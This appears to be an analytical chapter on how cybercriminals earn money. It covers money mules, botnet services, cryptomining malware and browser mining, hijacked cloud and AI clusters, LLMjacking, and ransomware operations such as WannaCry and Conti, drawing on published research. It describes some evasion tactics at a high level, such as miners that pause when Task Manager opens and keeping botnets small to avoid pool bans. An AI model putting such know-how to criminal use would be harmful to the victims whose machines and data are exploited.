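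Mules are hard to recruit in large numbers. The thief has to find somebody with a bank account, persuade them that forwarding money is a real job and get them to hurry. Sending too little wastes a mule whom the bank will soon catch, but sending too much may tempt the mule to keep the money or make the bank suspicious. The journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, reports that most of them handle a single transfer and are worth slightly less than $10,000 each to a gang.

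At that rate, Torpig alone would have needed about 300,000 mules a year to empty every account it captured. A 2010 Cisco security report estimated that there were up to 10,000 stolen credentials for every available mule. If that ratio applied to Torpig, there would have been less than one mule for the 8,310 logins it captured in ten days, and the accounts would have brought in less than $10,000, far below the lower estimate of $83,000. Cisco's ratio is an upper limit, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the number of stolen passwords is a poor guide to how much money they brought in.

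The prices are weaker evidence for the argument than they seem, because sellers on underground markets often cheat, and buyers who expect to be cheated won't pay much even for a working password. Florêncio and Herley made this point themselves in an earlier paper. But phishers' choice of targets also suggests that getting money out was the hard part. In 2007, 40% of phishing sites imitated PayPal, which lets users send money to strangers, while the four largest American investment firms, which managed more than $4 trillion, together attracted less than 1%. PayPal also accounted for more of Torpig's stolen logins than any other institution.

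*On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports Krebs's objection to the claim that mules are the real victims. He replied that the main victims are small and mid-size businesses, which are liable for their losses. This criticism is fair, because Regulation E protects consumers, and Florêncio and Herley limit their conclusions to American consumer accounts. Many mules are also too poor to repay the bank, which then bears the loss.

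The objection concerns who loses the money, though, and doesn't change the shortage of mules. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts, reported by Krebs, from American organisations that lacked consumer protection. The thieves moved about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million of it.

If money mules are the bottleneck, a gang that doubles its stock of stolen passwords earns almost nothing extra, because it has nobody to cash out the added ones. Torpig had automated the theft of passwords, which were plentiful, but mules were scarce and someone still had to persuade each one to take part.

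### Selling a service instead

Criminals can avoid bank transfers from victims by selling something to willing buyers. Spam advertising pills works this way, as do several other uses of a botnet.

In *click fraud*, infected machines click on advertisements. Advertisers pay for each click, and part of the payment goes to the owner of the website showing the advertisement, who may be the criminal or one of the criminal's customers. Three of the 20 malware families that Caballero and colleagues downloaded most often in August 2010 were built for click fraud, and the services distributed these programs almost continuously.

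They only occasionally distributed programs for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it fails. Caballero and colleagues suggest that this was because the attacks were done for hire, with machines bought as orders came in. Botnets built for other purposes could also be used for these attacks. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that the home connections in one such botnet, Torpig, could together send about 17 gigabits per second, even at the modest upload speeds of the time.

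An operator can also rent out the victims' network addresses. The customer's traffic passes through an infected machine, which acts as a *proxy*, so it appears to come from an ordinary household. This helps spammers and anyone else who wants to get past a website's defences against automated visitors. Torpig opened proxies on every machine it infected, and outsiders could reach about a fifth of these machines. Stone-Gross and colleagues checked the 10,000 addresses that contacted them most often against a respected blacklist and found only about 2.5% on it, so the rest still had a clean reputation that someone could sell.

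Renting out household internet addresses has since become a central business of botnets made of smart devices. BADBOX 2.0, which investigators exposed in 2025, consisted largely of cheap Android devices such as television boxes, some of which were sold with the malware already installed. Its operators used them for advertising fraud and as residential proxies. Aisuru, a descendant of Mirai built from routers and cameras, became known in 2025 for exceptionally large denial-of-service attacks, and its operators also began renting out proxies. Kimwolf, a related botnet that drew attention at the end of that year, used Android television boxes for both denial-of-service attacks and proxy rental.

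A captured television box holds few bank passwords, but it stays plugged in, its owner rarely checks it for malware, and it shares the household's internet address. A botnet operator can sell access to that connection without needing money mules to empty bank accounts, but still has to find customers. Mining cryptocurrency on captured machines requires neither mules nor customers.

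## How much did criminals earn by mining cryptocurrency on stolen computers?

People can earn Bitcoin and similar currencies by running miners, computers that help maintain each currency's public ledger. A miner gathers recent payments into a block, adds an arbitrary number and runs the result through a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random. If the output is below a set target, the block joins the ledger and the miner's owner receives newly issued coins. Otherwise the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a shortcut, so a computer's chance of earning coins is proportional to its *hash rate*, the number of attempts it makes per second.

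A single PC almost never wins a block of Bitcoin. At the difficulty of August 2017, a desktop making 10 million attempts a second would have needed more than 10 million years on average to win one, according to the dissertation *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities of Actors* (Huang, 2017). Most miners therefore join a *mining pool*, which combines the attempts of many machines and divides the coins among their owners according to the work each machine did. The pool measures this work by also counting outputs that meet an easier target, which a typical machine finds every few minutes.

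Mining pools are very convenient for a botnet operator. The pool pays every machine at the same rate, and the operator only has to supply an account name or a wallet address (the equivalent of an account number) to receive the coins. The operator doesn't have to find a buyer or negotiate a price. *Botcoin* (Huang, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2014), the first large study of mining botnets, calls mining a "particularly direct method" of making money from captured PCs.

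Mined coins are also easier to turn into cash than stolen bank passwords. Payments are very hard to reverse once the ledger records them, and anyone can sell coins on an exchange, a marketplace that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Huang traced mining income from ZeroAccess, a large botnet, and found that its operators sent more than 90% of that income to an exchange, typically within about a week. Somebody still had to open an account there and supply bank details to withdraw the money.

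However, the network issues coins at a fixed pace. Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of mining so that someone wins a block about every ten minutes, however many machines are trying. A captured PC therefore competes with all the other mining hardware in the world, and earns less whenever someone else adds a faster machine.

### Ten botnets and $118,000

Huang and colleagues ran suspicious programs in a controlled environment, or used records from others who had done so, and found more than 2,000 that mined bitcoins. They extracted the account names and wallet addresses that these programs gave to the pools. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so they could look up what the pools had paid to each address. Some pools listed only account names, so the researchers had to ask those pools' operators for the addresses or the earnings.

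They identified ten operations, which together earned at least 4,500 bitcoins between the end of 2011 and November 2013. The coins were worth about $118,000 when the pools paid them out, or roughly $59,000 a year for all ten. By comparison, Kanich and colleagues speculatively estimated that pharmacy spam brought in $3.5 million a year for a single botnet, Storm.

The total excludes three operations whose earnings Huang knew only from what pool operators remembered. One of them, DLoad.asia, may have mined 10,000 bitcoins, more than twice the measured total of 4,500. But it mined most of them when a bitcoin was worth about $1, so including it would add only about $10,000. By 30 November 2013 a bitcoin cost more than $1,100, and the measured coins would have been worth about $5 million. Most of the miners whose transfers Huang could follow had sold soon after mining and missed much of that rise.

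Mining proceeds were often split among many people. FeodalCash supplied mining malware to 238 affiliates, who installed it on machines they had captured in return for a share of the proceeds. The scheme had earned $15,941 by November 2013, an average of $67 per affiliate before FeodalCash took its cut.

Huang also gives a formula for what one machine earns in a day:

daily revenue = 86,400 × R × D × U

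A machine that mines all day earns, on average, 86,400 × R × D × U dollars, where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day, R is the machine's hash rate in millions of attempts per second, D is the number of bitcoins a miner can expect per million attempts, and U is the price of a bitcoin in dollars. On 30 November 2013, D was 8.22 × 10⁻¹² and U was about $1,100. A low-end PC made about 4 million attempts a second, so it earned 0.3 cents a day. A botnet of 10,000 such PCs would have earned $31 a day if all of them ran around the clock. During most of 2012, the same PC could earn more than 1 cent a day.

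Whether mining was profitable at 0.3 cents a day depended on what the machine cost. At the pay-per-install prices reported a few years earlier, the cheapest machines, mostly in Asia, would have earned back their price in two or three days. An American or British machine, at 10 to 18 cents, would have taken one to two months. If infections typically lasted about a week, as Huang suspects, buying American machines just to mine on them would have lost money. Similar processors mine equally well in Vietnam and the United States, but a bank password stolen in the United States is probably worth more. Consistent with this, Vietnam and Thailand had more than 70% of the detected infections of one botnet, Zenica, and Bulgaria had about half of another's.

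An operator who already used a botnet to send spam or click on advertisements could add mining at almost no extra cost, because those activities use little of a machine's processor. Huang and colleagues therefore expected mining to remain worthwhile for large botnets even after it stopped covering the cost of infecting new machines.

The owners of the machines paid for the electricity. Huang assumes that a processor draws 30 watts and that power costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those rates, the electricity for a year of ZeroAccess's mining cost $19,710, more than twice the roughly $8,000 that the operators received.

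Mining pools were well placed to stop botnet mining, because thousands of slow machines sharing one account look nothing like an ordinary customer. Many pools banned such accounts. Some botnet operators responded by routing their bots through their own server, so that the bots appeared to be one powerful miner. When a pool blocked the account of a botnet called HitmanUK, the person running it used the botnet to flood the pool with traffic. This stopped everyone from mining there for several hours, until the pool's operator gave in. Huang infers from the attack that the botnet was of considerable size at the time, yet it earned only 4 bitcoins from mining, worth $362.

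### Why criminals moved to Monero

Manufacturers ended Bitcoin mining on ordinary PCs by building chips that do nothing except compute Bitcoin's hash function. Huang describes mining systems that make 13 trillion attempts a second, the same number as three million low-end PCs combined. As miners started using chips like these, D fell faster than the price of a bitcoin rose. By the end of November 2013, one unit of hash rate earned close to a tenth of what it had earned at its previous low points, even though a bitcoin was worth more than $1,100.

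Botnet operators began switching to currencies that PCs could still mine competitively. The BMControl botnet had earned $46,301 from Bitcoin, more than any other operation with a measured dollar total. It moved to Litecoin in 2013 and made about $900 between April and August.

Monero, which appeared in 2014, suited criminals better than Bitcoin. Its hash function needs a lot of memory, which removes much of the advantage of specialised chips, and its developers change the function from time to time to make chips designed for the old version useless. These features let ordinary processors mine it efficiently (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018, *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining*). Monero also conceals who pays whom, so researchers can't trace payments on its ledger as they did with Bitcoin.

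Pools still record what they have paid, and many publish it. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019), in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, used these records for what was then the largest measurement of mining malware. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, including 1.2 million miners and supporting programs. They extracted the wallet addresses, asked the main pools what each address had received, and grouped samples into campaigns when they shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure.

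Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found 2,235 Monero campaigns that had received about 741,000 coins, or 4.37% of all the Monero in circulation. The Bitcoin botnets in the earlier study had never mined more than 0.4% of a day's new coins. The two researchers value the Monero at $58 million over about four and a half years, or nearly $13 million a year.

Most of the money went to a few campaigns. The ten largest took $38 million, including $20 million taken by one that the researchers named Freebuf. The other 2,225 averaged about $9,000 each over their lifetimes. These figures are revenues, before the criminals paid for infections or servers.

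On underground forums, a Monero miner disguised to get past antivirus software sold for an average of $35, and some programmers charged nothing upfront but took 2% of the proceeds. Buyers could choose a miner that ran only while the computer's owner was away, or one that paused when the owner opened Task Manager to see what was slowing the computer down. Forum members advised one another to keep each botnet below 2,000 machines so they could keep earning without being banned.

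The dollar figures are less certain than the coin figures, because nobody knows when the criminals sold. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used the exchange rate on the day of each payment where they had it, and an average of $54 a coin where they didn't. They valued one campaign's nearly 33,000 coins at $53,000. At $120 a coin, the 2018 price that Rüth and colleagues report, those coins would have been worth $3.9 million.

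The number of coins is probably too low. It leaves out pools that do not publish payments, including minergate, for which the researchers found 4,980 account names. It also omits most samples that fewer than ten antivirus products recognised as malicious, and any that hid their wallet from the analysis. A smaller error may inflate the number, because the researchers counted everything paid to a wallet found in malware, and some owners may also have mined on their own computers.

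### What happened when the algorithm changed

Monero's developers changed the hash function in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. Each time, legitimate miners had to install an update, while criminals had to update every captured machine or buy new infections. Most criminals did neither. About 72% of the campaigns had stopped producing valid work after the first change, 89% after the second and 96% after the third.

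Infected machines could keep running an outdated miner, computing hashes that no pool would accept. The owner still paid for the electricity, but the criminal earned nothing. The malware could run unattended for months, but it couldn't detect that its work had become worthless or adapt to the new hash function.

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil suggest frequent changes as a countermeasure, but they may overstate the effect. Of the campaigns, 63% lasted less than a year anyway, and some operators may have lost interest as the price of Monero fell from $400 at the beginning of 2018 to $120 later that year. The figures for March 2019 also come from only about a month after the change, when a few operators may not have finished updating.

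The mining was automated, but the campaigns that survived had attentive operators who revised the method. In September 2018 the researchers reported Freebuf's wallets to the largest pools, and one pool banned two of them the next month. The operator moved to another pool. A smaller campaign called USA-138, whose machines had connected to its first pool from more than 13,000 IP addresses, was also banned. Its operator switched pools too, and kept up with the change of algorithm in October.

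### Mining in the browser

Criminals could sometimes mine on a computer without infecting it. A service called Coinhive offered website owners a short script that made each visitor's browser mine Monero while the page was open. Coinhive kept 30% of the coins and paid out the rest.

Some owners used the script openly in place of advertising, and Coinhive had a version that asked visitors for permission, but many other owners didn't ask. In *A first look at browser-based cryptojacking*, Eskandari, Leoutsarakos and colleagues (2018) point out that a website's owner might also be a victim, if an attacker had broken in and added a script that paid the attacker.

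Rüth and colleagues searched more than 138 million web domains in 2018 and found mining scripts on fewer than 0.08% of them. Coinhive supplied at least three-quarters of those scripts. *End-to-End Analysis of In-Browser Cryptojacking* (2018) found Coinhive on about 82% of the mining sites in a separate collection.

To measure Coinhive's income, Rüth and colleagues repeatedly asked its servers for work, as a visitor's browser would. Each piece of work contained a fingerprint of the block Coinhive was trying to complete, so they could check whether new blocks on the Monero ledger were Coinhive's. Over four weeks, Coinhive mined 1.18% of all Monero blocks and earned 1,271 coins, worth about $150,000. It kept $45,000, leaving about $105,000 for all its customers, honest and criminal. The malware campaigns averaged 13,700 coins a month, about eleven times Coinhive's total.

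Other estimates of browser mining multiply a site's visitors by the time they probably spend there and the speed of their computers. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil consider this method unreliable and note that two such studies in 2018 produced estimates of $188,878 a month and $1.7 million. *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild* (2018) estimates that Pornhub, one of the most visited sites in the world, could have made up to $50,000 a day with Coinhive. That is $1.5 million a month, ten times what Rüth and colleagues measured for all Coinhive sites combined. Even on this generous estimate, Pornhub would have earned more from ordinary advertisements, about $81,000 a day.

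Rüth and colleagues assume that a browser computes 20 to 100 Monero hashes a second. At that rate, Coinhive's mining would have been equivalent to 58,000 to 292,000 visitors mining day and night, each producing 2 to 9 cents a day before Coinhive took its share. A visitor who stayed for ten minutes would have produced less than a tenth of a cent.

Coinhive, the dominant supplier of browser miners, closed in March 2019, according to a reference cited in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?* (2020). The closure did not affect the malware already running on people's computers.

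### Cloud accounts and AI hardware

A criminal can get more computing power per break-in from a company's cloud account than from a household PC. Cloud providers rent out computers by the hour, and an intruder who finds the right credentials on one rented computer may be able to start more machines at the customer's expense.

TeamTNT, active from late 2019, specialised in such targets. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), an article from the security company Sysdig, reports very little evidence that the group was more than one person. TeamTNT used a worm to break into badly secured cloud software and install a Monero miner, and ran the captured machines from a dashboard. Sysdig traced about 40 coins, worth $8,100 in April 2022, to ten of the group's wallets.

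Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) estimates that TeamTNT's victims lost more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar the group gained. According to Lang's article, Sysdig mined Monero on rented Amazon machines of various sizes, found that one coin took about $11,000 of computer time, and multiplied that by the number of coins TeamTNT had mined. Sysdig did not add up the victims' invoices, and anyone whose server was already paid for and half idle would have lost much less.

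The ratio also depends more on market prices than on anything TeamTNT did. A paying customer who mined Monero on the same Amazon machines would have got back about 2 cents per dollar spent. Huang's ratio for ZeroAccess was far lower, a little over two to one, because it covered only electricity, while a cloud bill also includes the hardware and the provider's margin. In both cases, mining recovered only part of the cost of the computing, so it makes sense mainly for someone who isn't paying that cost.

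TeamTNT allegedly broke into more than 10,000 systems in a single campaign. If all its earnings went to the wallets Sysdig found, it made at most 81 cents per system. Sysdig probably missed some, so the true figure may be higher.

Most rented cloud machines have no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. GPUs are also much faster than ordinary processors at many mining calculations. In 2013, a PC with a reasonable graphics card earned 25 times as much from Bitcoin as a low-end PC. The AI boom has put large numbers of GPUs into shared clusters, and attackers have started targeting them.

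Ray is open-source software that divides AI work among the machines in a cluster. In early November 2025 the security company Oligo found attackers taking over Ray clusters around the world and turning them into a self-spreading botnet. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) traces the break-ins to a flaw that had been public since 2023 and that Oligo had seen attackers use before. The flaw is "disputed", meaning not everyone agrees it is one. According to a Cloudflare briefing (2025), the attackers used Ray's own system for distributing work to spread a mining program across clusters of NVIDIA GPUs. Shoch and Hupp's worms at Xerox had also used a network's ordinary features to put idle machines to work, but the machines' owners had consented.

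The attackers used a flaw that was at least two years old, but the machines it exposed had become more valuable. One AI cluster can hold more computing power than thousands of captured home PCs, and mining on it probably earns far less than its owner pays to rent or buy it.

A thief can get more of that value by stealing the use of an AI model instead. In *LLMjacking*, someone uses stolen credentials to send requests to a language model that a company offers as a paid service, and the account's owner gets the bill. A thief who would otherwise have bought the same access saves its full price, while mining returned 2 cents on the dollar in Sysdig's tests. But a thief who wants cash has to find customers and agree on a price, which mining doesn't require. The stolen access usually sells at a discount, and the thief loses it as soon as the owner notices and cancels the key.

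### A few cents a day

A full-time job at $7.25 an hour pays about $14,500 a year. The table shows how many captured machines a criminal would have needed to earn that much from mining.

| Machine | Income per day | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-end PC mining Bitcoin, most of 2012 | More than 1 cent | Fewer than 4,000 |
| Low-end PC mining Bitcoin, 30 November 2013 | 0.3 cents | 12,700 |
| Browser mining Monero through Coinhive, 2018 | 2 to 9 cents | 440 to 2,000 |

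*Calculated from the figures of Huang and of Rüth and colleagues, for machines that mine day and night, before fees and the cost of infection.*

Real botnets needed more machines than this because people turn their computers off. Criminals captured that many repeatedly for more than a decade, so programs can almost certainly take computing power from strangers on a large scale.

Each computer earned them very little, however. At the end of 2013, a low-end PC had to mine for 39 days to earn what a minimum-wage worker earned in one minute. Mining can run on unattended machines like these because each attempt is independent of the others. The machines don't need to exchange data, and if one disappears, the operator loses a fraction of a cent a day. Most valuable computing jobs, including running a large language model, can't be divided this easily among slow, unreliable PCs.

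Mining also makes money only from a machine's processing power. A criminal would earn the same by mining on a hospital's server as on a teenager's old laptop if their processors were equally fast, although the hospital might pay a great deal to get its records back.

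## Why did the most profitable ransomware need the most people?

Ransomware makes money by selling victims access to their own data, which can be valuable to them even if it is worthless to a thief. A hospital, for example, needs its list of next week's appointments. The criminal doesn't have to find a buyer or recruit a money mule, and can charge as much as the victim is willing to pay to get the data back.

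In principle a program could do nearly all of this by itself. It would have to lock the data so that only the criminal could unlock it, collect the money without leading the police to anyone, and unlock the data for whoever paid. Criminals took 24 years to put those parts together.

### A floppy disk and a post-office box

In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, mailed floppy disks from London to about 20,000 people, drawn from the subscribers of a computer magazine and the address list of an AIDS conference. The disks were labelled as information about AIDS and contained a questionnaire that estimated the user's risk of infection. They also installed a hidden program that counted how often the computer started. After about 90 starts, the program scrambled the file names, hid the directories and demanded $189, payable to "PC Cyborg Corporation" at a post-office box in Panama.

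Every stage was slow or risky for Popp. Each target cost him a disk and a stamp, and each paying victim had to post a money order to Panama and wait for a reply. The police arrested him within months, although a British judge later ruled him unfit to stand trial. The locking was also weak, because the program used the same key to scramble and restore data, so anyone who took the program apart could find the key. Jim Bates, a British specialist who analysed the disk, soon gave away software that repaired the damage.

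### Why the victim can't recover the key

Adam Young and Moti Yung described a way around that weakness in *Cryptovirology*, a 1996 conference paper, and built a working prototype on a Macintosh. They used public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can unlock it.

In their scheme, the malware carries the attacker's public key. On the victim's machine, it generates a random key, k, and uses it to encrypt the files with a fast ordinary cipher. It then encrypts k with the public key, saves the result and erases k. To get k back, the victim has to send the encrypted copy to the attacker, who decrypts it with the private key and returns k.

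RSA, the best-known public-key method, shows why the victim is stuck. The attacker picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n along with a second number, e. The malware computes

c = k^e mod n

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The attacker reverses this with a private number d:

k = c^d mod n

Suppose p = 3 and q = 11, so n = 33, and e = 3. If k is 4, then k³ is 64, and dividing 64 by 33 leaves a remainder of 31, which is c. The attacker's d is 7, and dividing 31⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 4, the original k. Finding d requires p and q, which anyone can get by factoring 33. But real ransomware uses an n of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a way to factor a well-chosen number of that size on existing computers.

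Taking the program apart therefore doesn't help, because the private key was never in it. A victim who has paid can't unlock other victims' files either, because each machine generates its own k. But the programmers can still make mistakes. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, reported in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (February 2026) that a recent strain called VolkLocker had a flaw that let some victims unlock their files without paying.

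### Victims who move the money themselves

Young and Yung had worked out how to lock a victim's data, but attackers still needed a way to collect payment. CryptoLocker, which appeared in September 2013, was the first widely successful ransomware to combine strong public-key encryption with payment in Bitcoin.

Bitcoin helped ransomware more than it helped bank fraud because ransomware victims send the money themselves. The victim does the money mule's job by opening an account with an exchange, buying the coins and sending them to the criminal. The bank has no fraudulent transfer to reverse, because its customer approved every step. Software can handle the criminal's side by giving each victim a separate address, checking the public ledger for a payment and releasing the decryption key.

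Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues (2018) measured what this earned in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end*. According to The Morning Paper's summary of the study, *Tracking ransomware end-to-end* (2018), the team looked for the criminals' wallets by collecting payment addresses that real victims had reported, then infecting machines of their own to obtain more. They sent payments of 0.001 bitcoins, instead of a ransom, to 60 of those addresses. When the operators later combined these payments with real ransoms, they revealed 7,093 addresses belonging to the Locky strain and 8,526 belonging to the Cerber strain. The researchers then discarded transfers that didn't match the sums a strain was known to demand or the way its operators usually moved money.

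That left 19,750 likely ransom payments to five strains over 22 months, totaling $16,322,006, an average of $826 per payment. The strains brought in far more than the mining botnets in Huang's earlier study but, at about $9 million a year, less than the later Monero campaigns.

The ransomware total is a minimum. *Ransomware payments in the Bitcoin ecosystem* (Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont, 2018) estimated a lower minimum of $12.8 million for 35 strains from 2013 to mid-2017, and an earlier version of Huang's research estimated at least $25 million. Whichever estimate is used, two strains earned most of the money. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* reports that the earlier version of Huang's research credited Locky with $7.8 million and Cerber with $6.9 million.

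Damon McCoy, one of the researchers, told the journalist Brandom (2017), in *Ransomware Victims Have Paid Out More than $25 Million, Google Study Finds*, that Locky's big advantage was separating the people who maintained the ransomware from those who infected machines. But its prices were fixed in advance. Locky demanded multiples of half a bitcoin, and another strain, CryptXXX, had a short list of standard sums. With prices set this way, a law firm would be charged about the same as a student.

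### WannaCry

WannaCry, released on 12 May 2017, was both ransomware and a worm. It spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing service, using an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April. Microsoft had issued a patch in March. The worm encrypted the files on each machine, demanded $300 in Bitcoin, and searched for more machines to infect. Estimates range from 200,000 to more than 300,000 infected computers in about 150 countries. English hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

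Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old security researcher in England, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address before it did anything else. Nobody owned the domain, so he registered it that afternoon for about $10, expecting to count infected machines. This stopped the worm, because WannaCry quit without encrypting anything or spreading further when the address answered. Shoch and Hupp had deliberately built a stop packet into their worms at Xerox, but nobody knows for certain why WannaCry had a kill switch. The usual explanation is that its author wanted to avoid analysis. Some laboratories run malware in a closed environment that answers every web request, so a reply from an address that shouldn't exist would suggest that researchers were watching.

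The worm's three Bitcoin wallets had received about 340 payments by August 2017, when someone emptied them. The coins were then worth roughly $140,000. That works out to between 47 and 70 cents per infected machine, with one payment for every 600 or more machines.

The payment system was largely to blame. WannaCry was apparently meant to give every victim a separate address, but a bug made it use the same three wallets for everyone. When another $300 arrived, the ledger didn't show who had sent it. Victims had to send a message through the program and hope that somebody would match it to a payment and release their key. The worm had automated the break-ins but not this work, which its operators were unable or unwilling to do. Word soon spread that people who paid were not getting their files back, and the police and security companies told other victims not to pay.

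The kill switch also held down the total, because it spared many machines from encryption and their owners never saw a demand. So did the low ransom, which was $300 even for a hospital that might have paid thousands of times as much.

WannaCry was badly built, so its earnings don't show how much a well-built worm could make. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for it, and its developers may have lost control of it before it was ready. Even so, it made more per machine than the 9 cents that Storm's pharmacy spam brought in. If the payment system had worked and 1% of 200,000 victims had paid $300, WannaCry would have made $600,000, a large sum for a few days' work but a fraction of what Locky made.

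NotPetya appeared six weeks later. It looked like ransomware but was probably never meant to earn anything. It entered companies on 27 June 2017 through a tampered update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread inside their networks through the same Windows flaw and with passwords it found on infected machines. The attackers demanded $300 in an on-screen message and told victims to email proof of payment to a single address, which the email provider shut down the same day. Even if the address had kept working, the attackers could not have worked out a decryption key, because the "installation key" they told victims to send was random data. Their wallet received around $10,000, while the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The United States and Britain attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence.

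### People inside the network

In *human-operated ransomware* attacks, people work their way through one organisation's network and install the ransomware. These attacks developed alongside the mass-market strains and soon made far more money.

| Operation | How it reached victims | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Spread by itself | About $10,000 |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Spread by itself | About $140,000 |
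| Five strains including Locky and Cerber, 22 months | Mostly mass-market | $16.3 million |
| Ryuk, first year of operation | People inside the network | More than $61 million |
| Conti, 2021 | People inside the network | $180 million |

*The figures come from different methods. Ryuk's is the FBI's and Conti's is Chainalysis's. All are revenue before costs.*

*Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) explains how specialists divide the work. An *initial access broker* finds a way into a company's network and sells that access. The buyer is often an *affiliate*, who licenses ransomware from the group that develops it and carries out attacks for a share of the ransom. The affiliate explores the network, gains control of more machines and copies sensitive files before encrypting the victim's data. A threat to publish the files gives the victim a reason to pay even if it has good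 backups. Since 2019, about 80 groups have run websites for publishing the data of victims who refused to pay. The group that developed the ransomware usually runs the website and processes the payments.

Conti still used botnets for some of the early work. Its staff tracked infected machines through two of them, Trickbot and Emotet, which spread by mass email. The infections arrived more or less automatically, and then people decided which ones led to a company worth attacking. Herley's targeted attacker needs a visible sign of wealth, and a foothold inside a named company provides one because anyone can look up the company's annual revenue.

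Ransoms grew accordingly. The largest likely ransom that Gray and colleagues found was $9.5 million, paid to Conti or its predecessor Ryuk in March 2020. That was more than 11,000 times the average payment in the earlier data from Huang's team.

### Conti's payroll

In February 2022, two days after Conti declared its support for the Russian government, a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing the group's internal chats. The main file holds 168,624 messages from 463 accounts over 20 months. The news site Krebs on Security (2022) described much of it as "mind-numbingly boring".

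Conti had departments with their own budgets and managers. Programmers wrote the malware, and testers ran it against antivirus products. The testing never ended, because Microsoft updated Windows' built-in antivirus software about every four hours, and Conti had to check each time that its programs still got through. Administrators rented and maintained servers. Penetration testers, who broke into victims' networks, were on call at weekends and over New Year. The office staff worked five-day weeks in staggered shifts so that somebody was always there to fix the botnet or answer a victim who wanted to negotiate.

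A separate team of researchers looked up each victim's business and income, so that the demand would be high but still one the victim could afford. Negotiators then coaxed and threatened the victim, and they could decrypt a sample to prove that paying would work. WannaCry had no such researchers or negotiators. According to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022), the people in these roles received 0.5% to 1% of the ransom.

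Some employees didn't know who they worked for. One programmer who probably built a core part of Trickbot believed he was working on an advertising system. The group's leader, known as Stern, would offer such employees a raise when they found out.

A manager called Mango once sent Stern his monthly wage budget:

| Team | People | Monthly cost | Average each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
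| New team | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
| Intelligence on victims | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | $1,806 |

*From Gray and colleagues. Averages calculated. One member of the new team had not started yet.*

Conti's pay was poor for skilled programmers, and forum users mocked its job advertisements as recruitment for galley slaves. Low-level staff burned out and left, so the group was always hiring. It was also badly run. Several times a week someone had to beg for money to pay an overdue bill, and in September 2020 the group failed to pay for a domain name and may have lost control of some of its infected machines as a result.

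### What would saving labour be worth?

Mango's budget comes to $1.76 million a year. Gray and colleagues cite Chainalysis's estimate that Conti took $180 million in 2021, so the 81 salaries would have taken about 1% of that, and software that did all of those people's work for free would have saved Conti very little.

That sum leaves out most of the labour, though, because Mango ran only one part of Conti. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses where members had asked to be paid. Over the 20 months of the chats, that is about $13 million a year, or 7% of the 2021 revenue. The total includes pay for managers who earned far more than $1,806 a month. The researchers traced $1.2 million to one of them, known as Tramp.

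The affiliates' share was much larger still. At 17 of 32 confirmed Conti payment addresses, the ransom was immediately split into two exact percentages. Conti kept between 5% and 40%, most often 20%, and the rest presumably went to the affiliate. If Conti had kept 20% of all $180 million, affiliates would have received $144 million, about 80 times Mango's annual budget. The true figure is probably lower, because nearly half of the addresses show no such split and Conti's own hackers may have carried out some of those attacks.

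Office workers such as testers were paid much less than the affiliates who worked inside victims' networks, so automating the testers would save little. A program that could do an affiliate's job could in principle let whoever ran it keep most of the ransom, although part of an affiliate's commission covers purchased access, failed attacks and the risk of prison rather than labour.

Skilled time also limits how many companies a group can attack. Mango complained that Conti sometimes left victims without an answer for half a day, which made its affiliates nervous. An affiliate who spends a month on a small firm gives up the larger ransom that the same month might have brought in elsewhere. This gives small firms some protection, which they would lose if attacks took little skilled time. Whether revenue would then rise depends on how many of the additional victims paid.

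### More attacks, fewer payers

In 2025 ransomware groups claimed 50% more victims than the year before, but the total ransom payments Chainalysis could trace fell by 8%, from $892 million to $820 million. Chainalysis estimates that 28% of victims paid, potentially the lowest share on record. The founder of eCrime.ch, which supplied the count of claimed victims, told it that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

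Even the small drop in revenue may disappear. Chainalysis can count a payment only after it has linked the receiving address to a criminal group, which can take months or years. It first estimated the 2024 total at $813 million, then raised it to $892 million as it found more payments. The 2022 total rose by even more, 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to approach or pass $900 million as it identifies more payments. Its first estimate for 2025 was 1% higher than its first estimate for 2024.

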